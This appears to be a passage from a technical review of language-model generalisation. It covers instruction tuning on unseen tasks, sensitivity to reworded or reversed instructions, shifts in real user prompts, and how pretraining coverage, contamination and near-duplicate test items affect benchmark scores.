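Other recipes produced gains at smaller sizes. Wei and colleagues mention T0, an 11-billion-parameter model whose zero-shot performance on unseen tasks improved with tuning, and a pre-FLAN experiment with BART, which has only 140 million parameters. BART was tuned on solved examples as well as instructions, and it then did better on unseen tasks when its prompt contained examples. T0's size falls between the 8- and 68-billion-parameter models in the FLAN experiment, so its gains don't conflict with the FLAN result, but the BART result suggests that no fixed minimum size applies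 to every recipe.

Task collections grew after FLAN, and Super-NaturalInstructions has more than 1,600 tasks. The collection used to train Flan-T5, the model that Gupta and colleagues tested on contrast sets, includes step-by-step reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 beats GPT-3 on some benchmarks, so small models can gain from instruction tuning. This is weaker evidence about unseen tasks, because a collection of more than a thousand tasks leaves out few common types of task.

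### From trained tasks to new ones

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, followed the FLAN procedure to instruction-tune open models on 20,000 examples from 37 of the FLAN datasets. They varied how much NLI the training mixture contained, then tested the models on two NLI datasets. MNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so guessing gives 50%.

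The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Llama 2. The first two rows are for the untuned model.

| Instruction-tuning data | QNLI, 7B | QNLI, 13B | MNLI, 7B | MNLI, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 51.5 | 31.5 | 32.1 |
| None, but solved examples in the prompt | 52.3 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| Text-generation tasks only | 50.8 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| All clusters except NLI | 59.4 | 66.3 | 44.7 | 51.2 |
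| The same, plus the other NLI dataset | 58.6 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| The same, plus the tested dataset | 66.2 | 74.4 | 48.8 | 64.8 |

The larger model's accuracy rose steadily as the tuning data got closer to the tested task. Even when tuned on every cluster except NLI, it was far more accurate than the untuned model. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved, by 9 points on QNLI and 13 on MNLI, although Wei and colleagues had found that tuning made an 8-billion-parameter model worse on new tasks.

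The two results are not strictly comparable. An untuned model given a bare instruction may fail only because it does not treat the text as a request, whereas Wei and colleagues gave their untuned models prompts written for text predictors. The untuned Llama with solved examples is therefore a fairer baseline. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model still beat it by 7 points on QNLI and 3 on MNLI. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also describe leaving out only the NLI cluster, so their models may have benefited from training on paraphrase tasks, which the FLAN models did not.

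The larger model was more accurate on the held-out tasks but had a larger target drop. It scored 13.6 points lower on MNLI when its tuning data contained no NLI than when the data included MNLI, compared with 4.1 points for the smaller model. The smaller model's drop was small because it gained little from training on MNLI. The figures for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model come from a single training run, and those for the larger model average three. The three runs ranged from 60.4% to 69.4% on QNLI with NLI held out, so a difference of a few points between sizes could be chance.

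In the same study, a change of domain made little difference to a model that had trained on the task. MNLI has one test set from the genres in its training data and another from different genres. The larger model with MNLI in its tuning data scored 64.8% on the familiar genres and 65.0% on the others.

### Whether tuning adds new abilities

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that instruction tuning mostly makes it easier to use what a model learned in pretraining. They compared tuned models with untuned models given solved examples in the prompt, and found that both tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. On six tasks outside all the clusters, the tuned 13-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4%, while the untuned one averaged 44.6% with examples and 25.9% without. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the three scores were 51.0%, 58.2% and 0.7%. When the untuned model could not beat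 guessing even with examples, as on a task about tracking shuffled objects, the tuned model could not either.

This is good evidence for those six tasks, but the correlation across all the tasks is less persuasive. The tasks differ widely in difficulty, and some scores are accuracies while others measure the overlap between a model's text and a reference, so even two unrelated models would tend to score high on the same tasks and low on the others.

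The QNLI results suggest that instruction tuning can help with types of task the model was not tuned on. With examples in its prompt, the untuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 51.5%, barely better than guessing. After tuning on other types of task, it scored above 60% in all three runs. Tuning either taught the model something that helped with QNLI or drew out an ability that the examples in the prompt had not. More examples, or better ones, might have helped the untuned model just as much.

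### New wording for a familiar kind of task

People rarely phrase a request exactly as it appears in the training data. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would use for a range of tasks, and collected 319. They then gave five instruction-tuned models the same test questions, once with instructions from the models' training data and once with the students' instructions, so any loss of accuracy cannot be due to harder questions.

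The test sets were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. All five models scored lower on average with the new wording. The losses ranged from 2.2 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 to 5.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. The paper's introduction gives a loss of 6.9 points for Flan-T5, but the detailed results support only 2.2.

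A few tasks account for much of the loss. Alpaca's average fell mainly because its accuracy on one fact-checking task dropped from 51.4% to 18.1%. T0 fell from 99.6% to 60.9% on a task about ambiguous pronouns. The near-perfect 99.6% suggests that its training data may have contained almost the same questions. On MMLU, most models lost less than a percentage point.

The next table compares five sizes of Flan-T5. The BIG-bench figures are averages of the published scores for the 14 tasks.

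| Parameters | MMLU, familiar wording | MMLU, new wording | BIG-bench, familiar wording | BIG-bench, new wording | Drop on BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 29.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 37.0 | −2.8 |
| 250 million | 34.1 | 33.8 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 0.9 |
| 780 million | 41.1 | 40.7 | 53.4 | 48.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 billion | 48.1 | 47.5 | 60.6 | 57.0 | 3.6 |
| 11 billion | 53.2 | 52.7 | 64.7 | 61.9 | 2.8 |

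The smallest model lost no accuracy because its MMLU score was only a few points above the 25% that guessing would give. From 780 million parameters upwards the drop shrinks, but that trend depends on the fact-checking task, which accounts for more than half of the 780-million-parameter model's drop. Without that task, its drop would be 2.3 points, less than the largest model's. Sun and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably close this gap, at least up to 11 billion parameters. The larger models still scored much higher with either wording.

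Accuracy also varied with the wording of the instruction, which the average does not show. On the BIG-bench question-answering tasks, the standard deviation of the largest Flan-T5's accuracy was 1.8 points across familiar instructions and 8.5 across the students' instructions. A user whose wording happened to work badly could therefore lose far more accuracy than the average. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced this sensitivity somewhat, probably because the example shows what the user wants. Wei and colleagues likewise found that FLAN's accuracy varied less across templates when its prompts included examples.

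Sun and colleagues also gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 familiar instructions that belonged to a different task with the same form of answer. The model scored 57.4% with these wrong instructions and 56.8% with the correct ones written by students. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies too heavily on wording it has seen, but the difference is well within the variation between instructions. The model still responded to the content of the instructions, since its accuracy fell to 30.0% with a negated instruction and 39.3% with a nonsensical one.

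Some of the loss could be because the students' instructions were less clear. One way to check would be to swap the training sets. If Flan-T5 did better with Flan's wording and T0 did better with T0's, familiarity would be the likely cause.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. Sun and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained a short sequence of vectors, added in front of the input, so that the model would give similar output probabilities for an instruction and a paraphrase of it. On BIG-bench with newly worded instructions, this raised Alpaca's accuracy by 3.7 points and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5's by 1.8. Fine-tuning all the weights on the paraphrases lowered both models' scores.

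### Instructions that contradict habit

A new wording asks for the usual answer in an unusual way. An instruction can also ask for an unusual answer, such as "negative" for a favourable review. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, tested how well models obey such instructions on nine datasets, covering sentiment, NLI, paraphrase and the difference between subjective and objective sentences. A verbalizer is the word that a model must output for each label. They used three kinds:

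| Kind of verbalizer | Word for a favourable review | Word for an unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | "positive" | "negative" |
| Neutral | "foo" | "bar" |
| Reversed | "negative" | "positive" |

The text and the underlying task stay the same in all three conditions, so a model that followed instructions perfectly would have the same accuracy in each. Li and colleagues used several word pairs of each kind, including "1" and "0", with 100 test items for each pair and dataset. The prompts contained no solved examples.

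With natural and neutral words, accuracy generally rose with model size. Smaller models did worse with neutral words than with natural ones, but the difference almost disappeared for text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This fits the earlier experiment, in which the small InstructGPT models did poorly at inferring the meaning of "foo" and "bar" from examples.

Larger size did not help as consistently with reversed words. OPT-IML did worse as it grew from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, while Flan-T5 first got worse and then partly recovered. Both scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Vicuna and the OpenAI models improved with size, but accuracy was still lower with reversed words than with natural ones, by 11.8 points for ChatGPT and 15.7 points for GPT-4.

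In the hardest case, where the label names were swapped, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about 50%, but their results differed sharply between datasets. On SST-2, ChatGPT gained 1 point from the swap and GPT-4 lost 5. On SICK, an NLI dataset, ChatGPT lost 96 points and GPT-4 lost 99, so nearly every answer was wrong, whereas guessing would have got half of them right. The models must have judged the SICK sentences correctly and then used the ordinary label despite the instruction, which they had followed on SST-2.

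Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which greatly raised accuracy on the NLI datasets. Across all nine datasets, though, accuracy with swapped names remained lower than with natural names, by 16.8 points for ChatGPT and 24.3 points for GPT-4. These models date from 2023, and the results do not show how current models would do.

The test measures how well a model follows instructions more than how well it handles unfamiliar text. It resembles the experiment by Chu and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning left a model unable to give directions in a new format. In both cases, the model could lose almost all its accuracy without losing any understanding of the input.

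### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum used real prompts from WildChat rather than creating a shift artificially with task clusters or rewritten instructions. They kept the first English prompt of each conversation and the reply from OpenAI's model, and instruction-tuned three pretrained models on these pairs: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They tuned each model separately on 27 sets of prompts, which gave 81 models.

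The researchers built 192 pairs of training and test data, 64 separated by time, 56 by type of user and 72 by place. They grouped users by when each user first appeared in WildChat and how many prompts that user sent per day. The places were nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

For each pair, one model trained on mismatched prompts, such as those from Tokyo, and another of the same type and size trained on matching prompts, such as those from California. Both then answered the same 100 test prompts from California, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the mismatched model lost.

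| Prompts differ in | Lost, Llama 8B | Lost, Qwen 7B | Lost, Qwen 14B | Won, average | Tied, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 43.9% | 44.1% | 45.1% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 84.7% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 87.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The average loss rate over all the settings is 73%, which the paper describes as a large drop in performance. The judge recorded which answer was better but not by how much, so this figure is not a 73% fall in accuracy or any other measure of quality. If the judge slightly preferred the matching model's answer every time, the loss rate would be 100% even though the mismatched model's answers were almost as good.

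When the training and test prompts came from different times, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. This modest disadvantage grew as the delay between the training and test prompts increased. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on prompts from the first four periods lost 53% of its comparisons and won 30% on prompts from four periods later.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts that illustrated the shifts. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer. People who sent many prompts often reused a template, while people who sent few asked about a wider range of subjects. Prompts from different places reflected local culture, and one from Paris was in French despite the filter for English.

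### Why the mismatched models almost never won

Win rates of 1% to 2% are surprisingly low for models that started from the same pretrained model and trained on ordinary requests in the same language. Unequal amounts of training data are not the cause, because both models in each comparison trained on the same number of prompts (10,000 for time and user group, 5,000 for place) with the same settings.

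The cause also cannot be that some groups had better data, for example because they used a stronger OpenAI model more often. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of user groups and every pair of places in both directions. If the California data were better overall, the California model would lose few comparisons on prompts from Tokyo, and the average win rate would be far above 1%.

Repeated prompts are a more plausible partial explanation. The researchers removed exact duplicates and kept test prompts out of the training data, but they did not remove near-duplicates or separate users. If someone sent the same template hundreds of times with small changes, versions of it could therefore appear in both the matching model's training data and the test data, which would favour that model. This should matter most for heavy users, so it is a weaker explanation for the equally lopsided results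 in groups who sent few prompts.

The size of the shift does not explain the pattern either. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods by the MAUVE measure (average scores of 0.61 and 0.54), yet their loss rate was twice as high. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. To test on prompts from one period, the researchers trained the matching model on all periods up to and including that one, and the mismatched model on fewer of the same early periods. The two training sets therefore overlapped substantially, whereas those for different users or places did not.

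A control comparing two models trained on different random samples of the same prompts would help settle the question. The models should win about equally often, and a large imbalance would point to a fault in the comparison. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples to check their measures of shift (MAUVE averaged 0.96), but they don't report comparing models trained on such samples. Without that control, the time results are easier to trust than the near-total losses for user groups and places.

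The loss rates for the two Qwen models are almost identical, so doubling the size did not reduce the disadvantage of training on the wrong prompts. But these rates compare each model only with a matching model of its own size, as a target drop does. The 14-billion-parameter model could have the same loss rate as the 7-billion-parameter one even if it answered unfamiliar prompts much better. A direct comparison of the two sizes on those prompts would show whether it does.

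## When the test text was already in the pretraining data

A model fine-tuned only to write poems can still produce a recipe. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on poems and their titles, then gave it general requests. Its answers won 22.9% of automatically judged comparisons with those of an instruction-tuned Llama 2, against 2.4% for the model before fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues point out that recipes are out of distribution for the poems but not for the pretraining data.

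Many of the small gaps reported so far raise the same doubt. IMDb reviews are unfamiliar relative to SST-2, but a model pretrained on much of the web has probably trained on a great many amateur film reviews. Pretraining overlap is the presence in the pretraining corpus of text from the test domain, or of the test items themselves. A sceptic can build an objection from it in four steps:

1. Web corpora contain reviews, news and forum posts, so a test that is new relative to the fine-tuning data or the prompt may be familiar from pretraining.
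2. Models do better on text that resembles their pretraining data.
3. Larger models have usually trained on more text, so they have covered more of each domain.
4. Larger models may therefore have smaller gaps because more of the test was familiar to them, and not because they handle unfamiliar text better.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built for Tamil, notes that a Tamil web crawl brings in translated Wikipedia, news and exam material without anyone adding it. Such text is hard to keep out because it spreads from site to site. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that blocking the websites MMLU's questions came from reduced a corpus's MMLU contamination by only 1.5%.

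Developers usually train larger models on more text. The BERT models that Liu and colleagues compared are an exception, since all sizes were pretrained on much the same books and Wikipedia articles. At equal ID accuracy, the larger BERT models were more robust only on sentiment, while extra pretraining text made RoBERTa more robust on both sentiment and NLI. We would expect this pattern if the objection is right.

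### Transfer, coverage and memory

A small gap has at least three possible explanations. In transfer, the model learned something general in pretraining that also works on text unlike its training data. In coverage, the corpus already held plenty of text from the test domain, so little about the test was new. In memory, the corpus held the test items themselves, perhaps with their answers. The explanations make different predictions:

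| Source of the small gap | Test from a rare domain | Known items, reworded | New items of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Gap stays small | Little loss | Little loss |
| Coverage | Gap grows | Little loss, if the new wording is ordinary | Little loss |
| Memory | Gap grows, unless these items leaked too | Large loss | Large loss |

Rewording a test or writing a new one can reveal that a model memorized the original, but neither shows whether the model does well because it generalizes to a new domain or because its pretraining data covered that domain. To tell these apart, a researcher needs text from a domain that is rare in the pretraining corpus, and has to know the corpus well enough to confirm that it is rare.

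*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark designed to limit contamination, uses a school mathematics competition to illustrate the difference between memorizing questions and having seen similar ones. A model trained on the 2023 exam has not seen the 2024 questions, but it has seen many of the same kind. *LiveBench* treats this as fair, which is reasonable for a test of mathematics, but a good score doesn't show that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

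Pretraining data can also cover a test only partly. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, sorts tests by whether they match the pretraining mixture, draw on only some of its domains, or fall outside it. A test whose sources, format or style differ substantially from the mixture counts as outside it, even if the two look similar on the surface. By that standard, a corpus full of news articles might not cover questions about news articles.

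### Copied test items

Where researchers have been able to check, they have found little evidence that verbatim copying of test text explains models' scores. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model assigns more probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled order, which would suggest that it had memorised the file. Across five open models and eight benchmarks, the test found no pervasive copying and only mild signs of it for MMLU. *Agaram 2.5B* was evaluated on translation, with scores based on how closely the character sequences in its output matched a reference translation. On the test sentences that overlapped least with its training corpus, it scored 56.6 into Tamil and 55.2 into English, negligibly below its scores of 56.9 and 55.4 on the full set.

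Memorizing the test text can still make larger models score higher. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. A hundred copies is a lot for most benchmarks, but the trend suggests that much larger models would need fewer.

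Not every effect of model size comes from memorisation, however. Larger models' word probabilities are worse than smaller models' at predicting how long people take to read each word. Memorisation of the passages was one suspected explanation, but *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) compared the passages with two pretraining corpora and concluded that leakage was not the cause.

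Nobody outside the company can search a commercial model's pretraining data. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) notes that there is little firm evidence for or against contamination in these models.

### Near-copies and new test items

Searches for identical strings also miss paraphrased, translated or rebuilt test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these in Olmo 3's open training data. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item, however different the wording.

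Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in this data, as did 76% of the problems checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Of the filters that developers normally use, the best one caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All of them together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of such near-copies by splitting each benchmark in half, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or near-copies of one half, and testing it on both halves. They also tested it on related benchmarks. For MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, they used a set of detective puzzles (TrueDetective), and for MBPP they used another set of Python problems (HumanEval).

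| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Items with copies | Items without copies | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Near-copies | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Near-copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores improved as much on items with no copy in the training data as on items with one, so memorizing the items cannot explain the improvement. The model seems to have learned how the benchmark's items are constructed, which amounts to covering a very narrow domain. Fine-tuning on text that was only similar in topic to MuSR barely changed the score.

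Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, but the evidence for that is weak. Olmo 3 scores near chance on TrueDetective, so a flat score there could just mean that the puzzles are too hard for it, and near-copies of MBPP did raise the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

They then repeated the MuSR experiment at a realistic rate of four near-copies of each item per 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters ended 10 to 11 points more accurate on the items without copies than versions trained on clean data. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version got worse during training. The rate also comes from MBPP rather than MuSR, because the researchers found no near-copies of MuSR in Olmo 3's post-training data.

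Good scores on a newly written copy of a benchmark don't prove that a model can handle unfamiliar text. The models that Miller and colleagues tested scored almost the same on new Wikipedia questions as on SQuAD, so memory of the original questions cannot explain their scores. But the new passages also came from Wikipedia, on which BERT and most later models were pretrained, and the same models did far worse on Amazon reviews.

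Rewording a test sometimes exposes something like memorization. T0, for example, had a near-perfect score on ambiguous pronouns but lost much of it when the instruction changed. The best current models show little sign of this on new material, since their consistency on Humanity's First Exam was not far below what occasional random mistakes would produce.

### Matching the corpus to the test

The cleanest way to measure coverage is to train models that differ only in their corpus. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with three model sizes and four public collections of web text. They measured how well a corpus matches a test by comparing word frequencies:

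mismatch = −Σ<sub>w</sub> *Q*(*w*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*w*)

Here *Q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the test and *P*(*w*) is its share in the corpus. If "photosynthesis" is one word in a million in the corpus, each occurrence in the test adds about 20 bits to the total. If it is one word in 10,000, each occurrence adds about 13 bits. The mismatch is the total divided by the number of words in the test.

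For the largest models, which had 3.4 billion parameters, the corpus with the smaller mismatch gave the higher score on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison, even when that corpus had the worse reputation. For example, C4 gave better results on HellaSwag because its words matched that test better, although many researchers consider it less refined than newer collections.

These corpora also differ in quality and genre, so Kim and colleagues next varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked its documents by how much each one improved the match to seven target benchmarks, kept the top 20%, and trained new models on 70 billion tokens from that subset. The table shows the results for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

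| Parameters | Documents | Seven target benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Random | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| 1.3 billion | Best matched | 61.9 | 43.4 |
| 3.3 billion | Random | 62.8 | 44.9 |
| 3.3 billion | Best matched | 64.6 | 45.6 |

Better-matched text raised the smaller model's score on the target benchmark by 2.7 points, about three quarters of the gain from using a model two and a half times larger. Matching changed scores on the four other benchmarks by less than a point, which is within the variation between training runs. So on the tests it matches, a better-matched corpus can have an effect that looks much like an increase in model size.

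The table also counts against the strong form of the objection. All four models trained on the same number of tokens, yet the larger ones did better on both groups of benchmarks, so the amount of training text cannot explain their advantage. The advantage need not come from transfer, though, because a larger model may retain more of the same corpus.

Copied test items do not explain most of the gain. On a second corpus, the smaller model gained 4.1 points from better-matched text, and kept 3.4 of them after Kim and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. The measure did not predict scores on grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. Because the researchers chose documents by looking at the target benchmarks, the gains are an upper bound on what an ordinary corpus would give by chance.

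Pretraining data can cover a test's domain even when the test data is newer than the model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, show this for models that forecast series of numbers, not text. They tested 13 forecasting methods, some of them pretrained, on data from 2026, after all the pretrained models had been released. The pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best one had 28% less error than the best classical method. Visits to Wikipedia pages make up most of the pretraining data of TimesFM, one of the two main model families in the test. TimesFM ranked ahead of the other family, Chronos, by 0.53 places on Wikipedia data and by only 0.09 elsewhere. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series cannot explain this difference, although TimesFM's design might also suit that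 kind of data.

### Rare numbers and rare facts

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model is worse at arithmetic with numbers that appear less often in its pretraining corpus. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public corpus used to pretrain the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They then subtracted its accuracy on the rarest tenth of numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth.

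With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on problems with common numbers than on those with rare ones. It got most additions right, and the difference there was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the pretraining corpus. Smaller models from a related family got almost no problems right unless the numbers were common.

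Common numbers may also be easier because many of them are small or round, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Once a model has learned the rule for a task, how often a number appeared in the pretraining data can stop mattering. In one of their tasks, GPT-J was given eight examples and converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy, with no difference between common and rare numbers, presumably because it had learned to add a zero. The models they tested date from 2021.

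The evidence is stronger for factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

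Three checks tested whether obscure questions are simply harder. In the first, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the pretraining data, though they could read the relevant passage and BLOOM could not. The second retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many. This is the best evidence that frequency itself matters. In the third, putting the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt removed the disadvantage on rare questions.

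Larger models were more accurate, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM was over four times as accurate as the smallest. On questions with fewer than 100, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and Kandpal and colleagues extended the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people. The paper gives the estimate as 10<sup>15</sup> parameters in one place and 10<sup>18</sup> in another. Both are so far beyond the data, which came from one family of models with one training recipe, that neither is much of a forecast. The slope still shows that the larger models' accuracy also depended on the number of relevant documents.

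Later models show a similar weakness. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was 21% worse at spotting false statements when a language model assigned them a low probability. ChatGPT and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had larger drops. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also concludes from research published since then that scaling has raised average performance, but models still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge.

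### Passages that drift away from the corpus

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, found that reading comprehension can suffer from gaps in pretraining coverage even when the model is given the right paragraph. They took six question-answering datasets with passages from Wikipedia, including SQuAD and the yes/no questions of BoolQ. They then collected earlier or later versions of the passages from Wikipedia's edit history and asked the original questions about them.

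The study tested eight instruction-tuned models that have 1 to 13 billion parameters and public training data. It measured how similar each edited passage was in meaning to the article of the same title in the model's training corpus, on a scale where 1 means identical, and sorted the passages into ten bands by similarity. Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, the average fall from the most to the least familiar band was over 30%, and the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 71.1% to 12.5%. Across all models, each 0.1 drop in similarity went with a loss of about 7 points on BoolQ and 8 on SQuAD 2.0, but only 2 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several passages.

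Either familiarity or difficulty could explain this decline. Doctoral students who answered a sample of the questions did not do consistently worse on the less similar passages, which favours familiarity. Pretrained models without instruction tuning showed the same decline, as did models that reasoned step by step.

The BoolQ result is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage. For the OLMo models, this removed between 36% and 61% of BoolQ. Because BoolQ questions are yes/no, the remaining ones are those the model had answered wrongly or declined to answer, and it can get them right only by using the passage to change its response. A model can therefore score 12.5% where guessing would give 50%. The fall in accuracy shows that the models were less likely to give up a wrong belief when the passage was unlike the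 version in their corpus. Their accuracy on all of BoolQ would have fallen by much less.

The edits may also have made some BoolQ questions unanswerable. In datasets where the answer is a phrase from the passage, the researchers could check that the phrase had survived the edit. They couldn't do this for BoolQ, where the answers are "yes" or "no", and removed only very short passages. The lowest bands probably also contain few questions, since most edits are small. An accuracy of 12.5% could come from one right answer in eight.

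Familiarity probably contributes, given the results for people, but how much is uncertain. A direct test would give passages from both versions of an edited article to two models, one pretrained on the older version and one on the newer. If familiarity is the cause, each model should do better on the version it was trained on.

### Adding the pretraining data to the measure

Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD score exceeds the score a trend predicts from its ID score. It therefore depends on which test counts as ID, and when models are pretrained on different data, no single test is in distribution for all of them. Shi and colleagues examined how this affects image classifiers by comparing networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC or LAION, two collections of captioned images from the web.

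When ImageNet accuracy was the ID score, the web-trained models appeared more robust than their accuracy predicted. When the ID test came from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models appeared more robust than the YFCC ones. Both results occur because a model scores relatively badly on an ID test from the other group's training data, so the trend predicts a lower OOD score than the model gets.

Their solution is to use an ID test for each training set. If *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the predicted OOD accuracy is

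β(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) = expit( *w*<sub>1</sub> · logit(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + *w*<sub>2</sub> · logit(*a*<sub>2</sub>) + *c* )

so the trend line becomes a plane. To build an ID test from web images, which have no labels, they matched the captions to ImageNet's class names. They fitted each plane to more than 100 models, including many trained on mixtures of the two sources. The table shows average effective robustness over four shifted test sets, in percentage points.

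| Training data | One ID test (ImageNet) | Two ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, in the comparison with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The advantage of the web-trained models nearly vanished. An extra variable always improves a fit somewhat, but here the improvement was very large. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, the line explained 22% of the variation among the models and the plane explained 98%. The method also worked fairly well on models not used in the fit. The effective robustness of larger published CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 on average, although it was still 7.5 on ImageNet-R.

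The web-trained models are still as accurate on unfamiliar photographs, but the explanation is now that their training data prepared them for those photographs. The method can also explain away too much of a model's OOD success. If LAION contains many drawings, an ID test drawn from LAION will partly measure skill with drawings, and a model's success on ImageNet-R will then look like ordinary ID accuracy. Shi and colleagues assume that the two training sets are more like each other than like the OOD tests, and acknowledge that tests intended as OOD may not be OOD for models trained on the web.

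They leave text for later work. A version for text would be limited to models with public pretraining corpora, such as OLMo and Pythia. Each major source in the corpus would need its own labelled test, kept out of pretraining. Most web text has no labels, though the star ratings next to reviews could serve as labels for sentiment, just as captions served as labels for images. Researchers would also have to train many models on each corpus and on mixtures, as Shi and colleagues did for images. Instruction tuning adds another training distribution, which would also need a test.

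Of the results in earlier sections, the high effective robustness of prompted models in question answering is the most vulnerable to this correction. The study by Awadalla and colleagues used SQuAD as its only ID test. The fine-tuned models had trained on SQuAD, whereas the prompted models had been pretrained on web text, which was also the source of several of the 15 OOD sets. Adding an ID test made from web text might shrink the prompted models' advantage, as it did for CLIP.

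### Coverage as a route to robustness

Someone who wants to classify laptop reviews has no reason to care whether a model does this through transfer or because its pretraining data was full of laptop reviews. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this response to their work, which argues that developers can aim to bring all common tasks into the training distribution instead of generalising beyond it. They accept the argument as valid but ask developers to state this aim openly, because people usually interpret test scores on the assumption that training and test data are separate.

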